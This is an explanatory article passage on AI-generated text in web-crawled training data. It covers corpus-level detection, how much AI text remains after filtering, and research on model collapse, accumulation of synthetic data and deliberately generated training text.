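Both laws concentrate on synthetic data that a developer makes deliberately, and neither requires an estimate of how much AI text came in unnoticed with a web crawl. A developer could truthfully report that it had generated no synthetic data even if it had trained on millions of AI-written pages. The domain lists and dates are more useful for this purpose, because a researcher could make a rough estimate by running a detector on pages from the same sites and periods.

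### Screening a whole corpus

When a collection has no reliable records, its builder can look for signs of AI in the text. Most detectors score one document at a time. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, published that September, instead propose scoring a whole corpus, or large pieces of one called shards, by comparison with human text from before the spread of language models. They measure

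- the variety of words, which tends to be lower in AI text
- the frequency of rare words and phrases, which tends to fall off faster
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is, since they tend to disagree less about AI text.

These three measurements form a list, f. The pre-AI reference text gives their usual values, μ, and a matrix, Σ, describing how much they normally vary and how far they vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

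s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

With a single measurement, the score would be the number of standard deviations from normal. With three, the matrix also keeps the score from counting the same oddity twice, since a corpus with few rare words, for instance, will probably have less variety too. The program flags a shard when its score is higher than nearly all scores for comparable human text.

Myakala and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5 percent. When they set the cut-off using the same 15 documents that had supplied the normal values, they wrongly flagged 21 percent of human text in the legal, clinical and encyclopedic categories. Setting it with a separate sample of 100 documents brought the false positive rate in every category to between 4 and 7 percent. Legal contracts are far more repetitive than news stories, so each category also needs its own reference text.

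The evidence that SynthSentry can find AI text in a real crawl is very weak. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues built small collections from eight ordinary sentences and six repetitive templates. SynthSentry's score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of template text, but word variety alone did better, at 0.97. This is unsurprising, since repetitive templates have little word variety. Fluent text from a current model would be much harder to detect.

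Myakala and colleagues also tested SynthSentry on text from real language models, but the models were very small, and each group had 12 human and 12 generated documents. Most of the human text in the false positive test came from templates too. They acknowledge these limits and list several experiments they have not run, including comparisons with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT and tests on text from models trained on other models' output. They also assume that nobody is trying to fool the program.

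Another experiment showed how filtering can go wrong. Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts into a collection of 37 shards, most of them filler. The filler was repetitive template text in one version of the test and text from a small language model in the other. They removed the highest-scoring shards in stages and trained a small model on the rest. Before any removal, the model learned all eight facts in the template version and seven in the language-model version. After they removed three quarters of the shards, it learned only six and five respectively, because the filter had already removed all or nearly all of the filler and was deleting the facts. The test couldn't show a benefit from filtering because the filler had done little or no harm.

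Computing time is a further obstacle. Running the three small models on a billion tokens would take five to ten months on one processor core, and training datasets often contain trillions of tokens. Using the models only on borderline shards cuts the time by about 62 percent. Graphics processors would be much faster, but Myakala and colleagues had none available.

### What a filter leaves behind

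A filter can remove most AI text and still leave a noticeable amount in the dataset. With the base rate b, false negative rate m and false positive rate f, the share left is

AI share after filtering = bm / [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose a crawl has 100,000 pages of equal length, and AI wrote 30 percent of them. A filter misses 10 percent of the AI pages and wrongly removes 0.5 percent of the human ones. This leaves 3,000 AI pages and 69,650 human pages, so about 4 percent of the remaining text is AI-written. If the filter misses 25 percent of the AI pages, 7,500 remain, and their share is about 10 percent. To get the AI share below 1 percent, the filter would have to miss no more than about 2.3 percent of the AI pages.

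Epoch AI's tests showed that miss rates of 10 or even 25 percent are realistic for AI text that imitates an author's style, but detectors catch plainly prompted text much more easily. The miss rate for a real crawl therefore depends on how people produced its AI pages.

False positives matter less here than they do to an editor. If the filter wrongly removed 5 percent of human pages instead of 0.5 percent, the AI share would rise only from 4.1 to 4.3 percent. Nobody is accused when a program drops a web page from a training set, so a builder with plenty of text can use a stricter filter than a university could. Whether removing the remaining 4 percent is worth losing more human text depends on how much it harms the model.

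Watermarks could help if builders had access to the detectors. Suppose half of the 30,000 AI pages carried a watermark, and the companies' detectors caught 80 percent of those at a false positive rate of 1 percent. If the detectors and the first filter missed pages independently, using both would reduce the AI share from about 4 percent to 2.5 percent. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because heavy editing can cause both to miss the same page.

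An average false positive rate can also hide large losses for one group. Suppose that learners of English wrote 7,000 of the 70,000 human pages, or 10 percent, and the filter wrongly removes a fifth of their pages but only 0.5 percent of everyone else's. It keeps 5,600 of the learners' pages and about 62,700 of the others, so the learners' share of the human text falls to about 8 percent. The overall false positive rate is only about 2.5 percent, which might not worry anyone who didn't check the groups separately.

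A corpus builder who knows which sites these writers use could set a looser cut-off for those sites, or collect more of the writers' pages to replace those lost. A looser cut-off would also let more AI text through there, and collecting more pages won't help if the filter keeps discarding one particular style.

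## Does undetected AI text cause model collapse?

A filtered web crawl may still contain several percent AI text, and the dataset builder must decide whether removing it is worth losing more human writing. The evidence suggests that this remaining text is unlikely to cause model collapse as long as developers keep training on human writing too. Even without collapse, it can make models' output less varied and help their errors persist.

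### How copying loses variety

Collapse is easiest to follow in a model with only two numbers. Suppose a program takes the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution, the bell curve defined by a mean and a variance. It draws 100 invented heights from that curve, fits a new curve to those alone, and repeats the process. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too low on average, because it measures how far the sample spreads around its own mean instead of the true one. With n samples per round, the expected variance after t rounds is

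original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The loss is greatest at the extremes. People more than two of the original standard deviations from the average start out as 4.6 percent of the population, but if the variance has fallen to 37 percent and the mean hasn't moved, they make up only about 0.1 percent.

Correcting the bias in the estimate doesn't prevent this. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) uses the corrected estimate, which keeps the expected variance constant, and proves that the variance still shrinks toward zero with probability 1. The average stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few runs while it shrinks in most. With 100 samples per round, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective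 on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues against judging collapse by average error, since a developer trains one sequence of models and can't average over many.

More data slows the loss. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that in simple cases like this one, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in use. If the sample size in the height example grew from 100 to 400, then 900 and so on, about 98 percent of the variance would remain on average, no matter how many rounds followed.

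Rare topics can vanish in a single round. If a topic appears in a share q of all texts, the chance that a sample of M texts misses it completely is

(1 − q)ᴹ

A topic found in one text in 100 will almost certainly appear in a sample of 1,000 texts, but a topic found in one text in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent. A program that only reproduces the frequencies it has seen can never recover a lost topic. A larger sample makes this topic less likely to be lost, but the rarest topics remain at risk. A one-in-a-million topic has the same 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million texts.

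Language models can combine what they have learned, so they don't lose topics in exactly this way. But they add errors of their own, because training is imperfect and a network can't represent every pattern in its data.

### The experiment that raised the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation for each 64-token block. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

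That example comes from a harsh test. In one version of the experiment, the later models trained on no original text. In another, each round included a random 10 percent of the original data, and Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation. They also generated text by favoring highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random from the model's full range, which probably sped up the loss of variety.

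Even without original data, the average damage was smaller than the jackrabbit example suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell and leveled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. But a single average can hide changes in what the models write. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some strange text that it would never have produced.

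### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers don't delete the web each time they train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the old data in every round with adding new synthetic data to it. They analyzed linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let E be the first model's error on new data. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the error after k rounds is

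E × k

That result comes from *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024). If the data accumulate instead, the error is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

When data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the collection when they arrive, so their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, accumulating the data has raised the squared error by less than two thirds, while replacing them has multiplied it by 100. The bound holds even though the original data have shrunk to 1 percent of the total by round 100.

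Language models behaved the same way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Test error rose over the rounds when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the old ones. The larger dataset alone doesn't explain this, because models trained on an equally large but fully synthetic dataset still got worse, though more slowly. In regression, error in that case grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The "real" stories in these experiments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the tests show the value of keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

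Accumulation didn't preserve everything. In a similar test with images of faces, the models still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories. Test error also rose slowly. A developer who checked only whether the error stayed bounded would have missed the loss of these details.

### When more data stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, came to a gloomier conclusion about mixed data. They also studied regression, but let the dataset grow while the synthetic share stayed fixed. For a large dataset, the error is approximately

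σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of inputs, n the number of examples and p the synthetic share, while c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. Adding more data shrinks σ²d/n toward zero but leaves p²c² unchanged, so the error eventually stops falling. Dohmatob and colleagues warn that this can happen when as little as 1 percent of the data is synthetic.

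The size of that floor matters, though. If σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, then 10 percent synthetic data gives a floor of 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches at 10,000 examples. With 1 percent, the floor is 0.0001, which the ordinary error reaches at a million examples. "Collapse" here means that improvement eventually stops, which can happen when a model is already very accurate.

The floor also depends on the synthetic data having errors that never shrink. If c is zero, the floor disappears. In the accumulation experiments, by contrast, the synthetic data came from models trained on the original data, and a larger original dataset would have made those models more accurate. The two results are therefore compatible, since errors can stay bounded over many rounds while a fixed share of poor data limits what a developer gains from collecting more.

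Dohmatob and colleagues also tried giving synthetic data less weight, assuming the developer knew which data were synthetic. As the dataset grew, the best weight for the synthetic data approached zero. Labels of origin would help in this setting, mainly by letting the developer discard the synthetic data.

Their evidence from language models is weaker. When they mixed synthetic children's stories into the training data of small GPT-2 models, moderate amounts slowed the models' improvement. They expected the improvement to level off eventually but didn't observe this.

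### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Much of the dispute arises because researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as any rise in average error, a catastrophic rise, or a rise without limit. Others define it as a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, the blurring of distinct groups, or the invention of things absent from the real data. Another defines it as a change in how much a model improves with more data.

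Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about model collapse from the same image-generation experiment, in which the error doubled by the fifth round of training and then leveled off. Those who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because it had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely if developers keep old data, collect more and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many or how quickly. Because Schaeffer also helped lead the accumulation study, this review isn't a neutral assessment of it, and the review's more pessimistic finding about rare cases deserves particular attention.

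Total collapse and the loss of rare cases also happen at different speeds. In the simplest copying model, the expected time until only one outcome remains grows with the size of the dataset, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. But a dialect or disease that appears only a few times in the data can disappear in the first round.

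### Learning without labels of origin

Developers often can't tell which examples from the web are synthetic. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a setting where a share α of each round's new data comes from the previous model and isn't marked as synthetic.

They began with the task of estimating an average. If at most half of the new data are synthetic, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, just as it would with clean data. Above one half, it falls more slowly, in proportion to

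1/t²⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾

At α = 0.75, cutting the variance to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds instead of 10 times. If everything after the first round is synthetic, the variance settles at π²/6 times its starting value, and the learner would do better using only the original data.

A classifier that learns from its own output can go wrong permanently. Amin and colleagues considered a learner that always picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on its training data, a method known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). Suppose the first dataset contains no example of a rare case, and the learner guesses its label wrongly. The next dataset then mixes correct labels from the world with copies of the wrong guess. If the share of copies, α, is more than half, the wrong label may always outnumber the right one. If the two labels start with equal counts, the chance that the wrong one takes an immediate lead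 and never loses it is 2α − 1, or 20 percent when α is 0.6.

Most estimates put the AI share of the web below half, although Graphite's figure for new articles and listicles is about half. The proof concerns a learner with a single rule to find, so it doesn't establish 50 percent as a safety limit for language models. But the mechanism is plausible for obscure facts. A wrong birth date for a minor composer could easily appear on more AI-written pages than the right one does on human-written pages, even if most of the web is human-written.

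Other methods can overcome the problem at any synthetic share below 100 percent. In one, the learner finds the previous model's mistakes by looking for labels that disagree with it, since those labels can't have come from that model. Amin and colleagues don't need to know which examples are synthetic, but they need the previous model and the synthetic share. They also assume that the real data contain no errors. A web crawl mixes the output of many companies' models with human mistakes, so a disagreement there would be much weaker evidence that the previous model was wrong.

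### Synthetic text made on purpose

Developers also train on synthetic text deliberately, and the results can be very good. The quality of the source seems to matter more than whether it is a machine. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes theoretical networks in which a model that learns only from synthetic data can avoid collapse if its source is stable, while unstable sources cause collapse in the models that depend on them.

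*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of different mixtures of training text by training more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rephrased, and some was new textbook chapters. The study scored each model by its prediction error on held-out text, most of it from a wide range of sources.

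| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased pages, two thirds web text | Same error 5–10 times faster with large datasets |
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third synthetic textbooks, two thirds web text | Lower error after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds synthetic textbooks, one third web text | Higher error |
| Synthetic textbooks only | Notably higher error |

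The same share of synthetic text can therefore help or harm training, depending on how it was made. A developer who removed everything labeled as AI-generated would lose the rephrased pages that sped up training. Kang and colleagues studied only one round of generation, so their results don't cover what happens when models rephrase text that earlier models already rephrased.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias, goes further by using only synthetic training text. The developers generated almost 80 billion tokens, mainly questions and answers based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with about 600 million parameters scored 11 to 17 points higher than identical models trained on ordinary Wikipedia text or educational PDFs. The comparison models' training text contained far fewer questions and answers, which may explain part of the gap. Pleias' model also scored poorly against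 other open models on tests of broad web knowledge, probably because its training text drew on so few sources.

Asking one large model for questions produced a narrow range of phrasings and formats, even when the instructions changed. To get more variety, the developers trained a separate model to write questions and varied six features, including question type, difficulty and the kind of user asking. They also made a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, correction or cautious reply, so that the model trained on them wouldn't learn to answer everything confidently.

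Dataset builders can control how they make synthetic training text, but they have no such control over AI text that enters a crawl by accident. They don't know what source material or instructions produced it, and thousands of people may have typed much the same request. Some writers check and correct what they publish, but a spam site may publish everything it generates. Success with synthetic text made on purpose is therefore poor evidence that AI text collected by accident is harmless.

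### Treating contamination as an epidemic

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, compares the spread of synthetic text to an infection passing back and forth between datasets and models. Each "infected" model contaminates new datasets, which then infect new models. Whether the infection keeps spreading depends on

R₀ = √[β₁β₂ / ((γ₁ + μ₁)(γ₂ + μ₂))]

Here β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which datasets and models become contaminated. Detection cleans datasets at rate γ₁, developers retrain models on clean data at rate γ₂, and old datasets and models go out of use at rates μ₁ and μ₂. Contamination persists if R₀ is above 1, and in Wang's main scenario it is 2.62.

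Wang then varied all six rates to see which most influenced R₀. Detection came first, with a sensitivity score of 0.324, followed by dataset contamination at 0.280 and retraining at 0.277. This is weak support for investing in detectors because, as Wang acknowledges, the ranking depends on the formula and the assumed ranges. Detection and retraining enter the formula in the same way, so detection ranks higher only because of the numbers Wang chose for each.

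In the main scenario, controlling contamination through detection alone also looks difficult, because the monthly rate of cleaning datasets would have to rise from about 0.1 to 0.8 to bring R₀ down to 1. The model assumes that the contamination is harmful, which is the point in dispute.

Wang's experiments are more informative. In each round, Wang fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on 2,000 encyclopedia passages. A fixed share of the passages came from the previous round's model, and the rest were new human text.

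| AI share of training passages | Perplexity on human text after seven rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

When three quarters of the training text was AI-written, perplexity rose by only about 15 percent. Without any human text, perplexity almost quadrupled, and a measure of the variety of word pairs fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Since nobody selected or corrected the AI passages, this is closer to accidental contamination than the experiments with carefully made data are. But the models were small, the mixed runs added new human text every round, and each model started from GPT-2's original training. A web crawl will have a similar supply of new human text only if people keep writing and publishing it.

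### What labels of origin would add

Developers can prevent outright collapse without a label on every page. They can keep training on older human text, which leading AI companies have already collected, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. They can also add new text from sources they know.

Repeated errors have to be found by checking the content, because a label of origin would neither reveal nor correct a wrong drug dose. Labels could, however, help with counting independent sources. If one model wrote 50 pages that give the same wrong dose, those pages amount to one source. A program that removes duplicates will miss them if the wording differs, but a record of which model wrote each page would show their common origin.

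Loss of variety is harder to prevent without knowing origin, because every text can be accurate and well written. Suppose people mention a certain regional spice in 10 percent of recipes, and a model mentions it half as often as its training data do. If AI writes a share a of each new dataset, the share of recipes with the spice eventually settles at

10% × (1 − a) / (1 − a/2)

With 35 percent AI text, the spice's share settles at about 7.9 percent, and with 90 percent AI text, at about 1.8 percent. If AI writes everything, the spice disappears. These invented numbers show how a model can lose variety without collapsing. Someone checking each recipe would find nothing wrong, but a model builder who knew which recipes came from AI could limit their share or give the human ones more weight.

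Using several different models may also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that variety among models reduces "knowledge collapse", a continuing narrowing of ideas. Wang found only a small benefit from mixing the output of three or five models when all the training text was synthetic, and none when half was human. But those models were all versions of GPT-2, so they may have had the same blind spots.

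Selecting text for quality can counteract the drift if the selector has a good standard. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, trained a filter to choose samples that pull each new estimate back toward the original data. The filter prevented collapse in simple statistical distributions without needing ever larger samples. However, it has to learn from examples that someone has marked as good. If those examples leave out unusual dialects or minority opinions, the filter may also remove such text from the new data.

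Reliable labels may be most useful on the texts that developers use for testing. If a test set contains AI text, a model that has lost variety could score well because it predicts other models' habits. A developer could avoid this by testing on a few thousand documents known to be written by people, including many with rare topics and styles. Collecting these would take far less work than labeling a billion web pages, and testing on them would show whether the AI text left in the training data is doing any harm.
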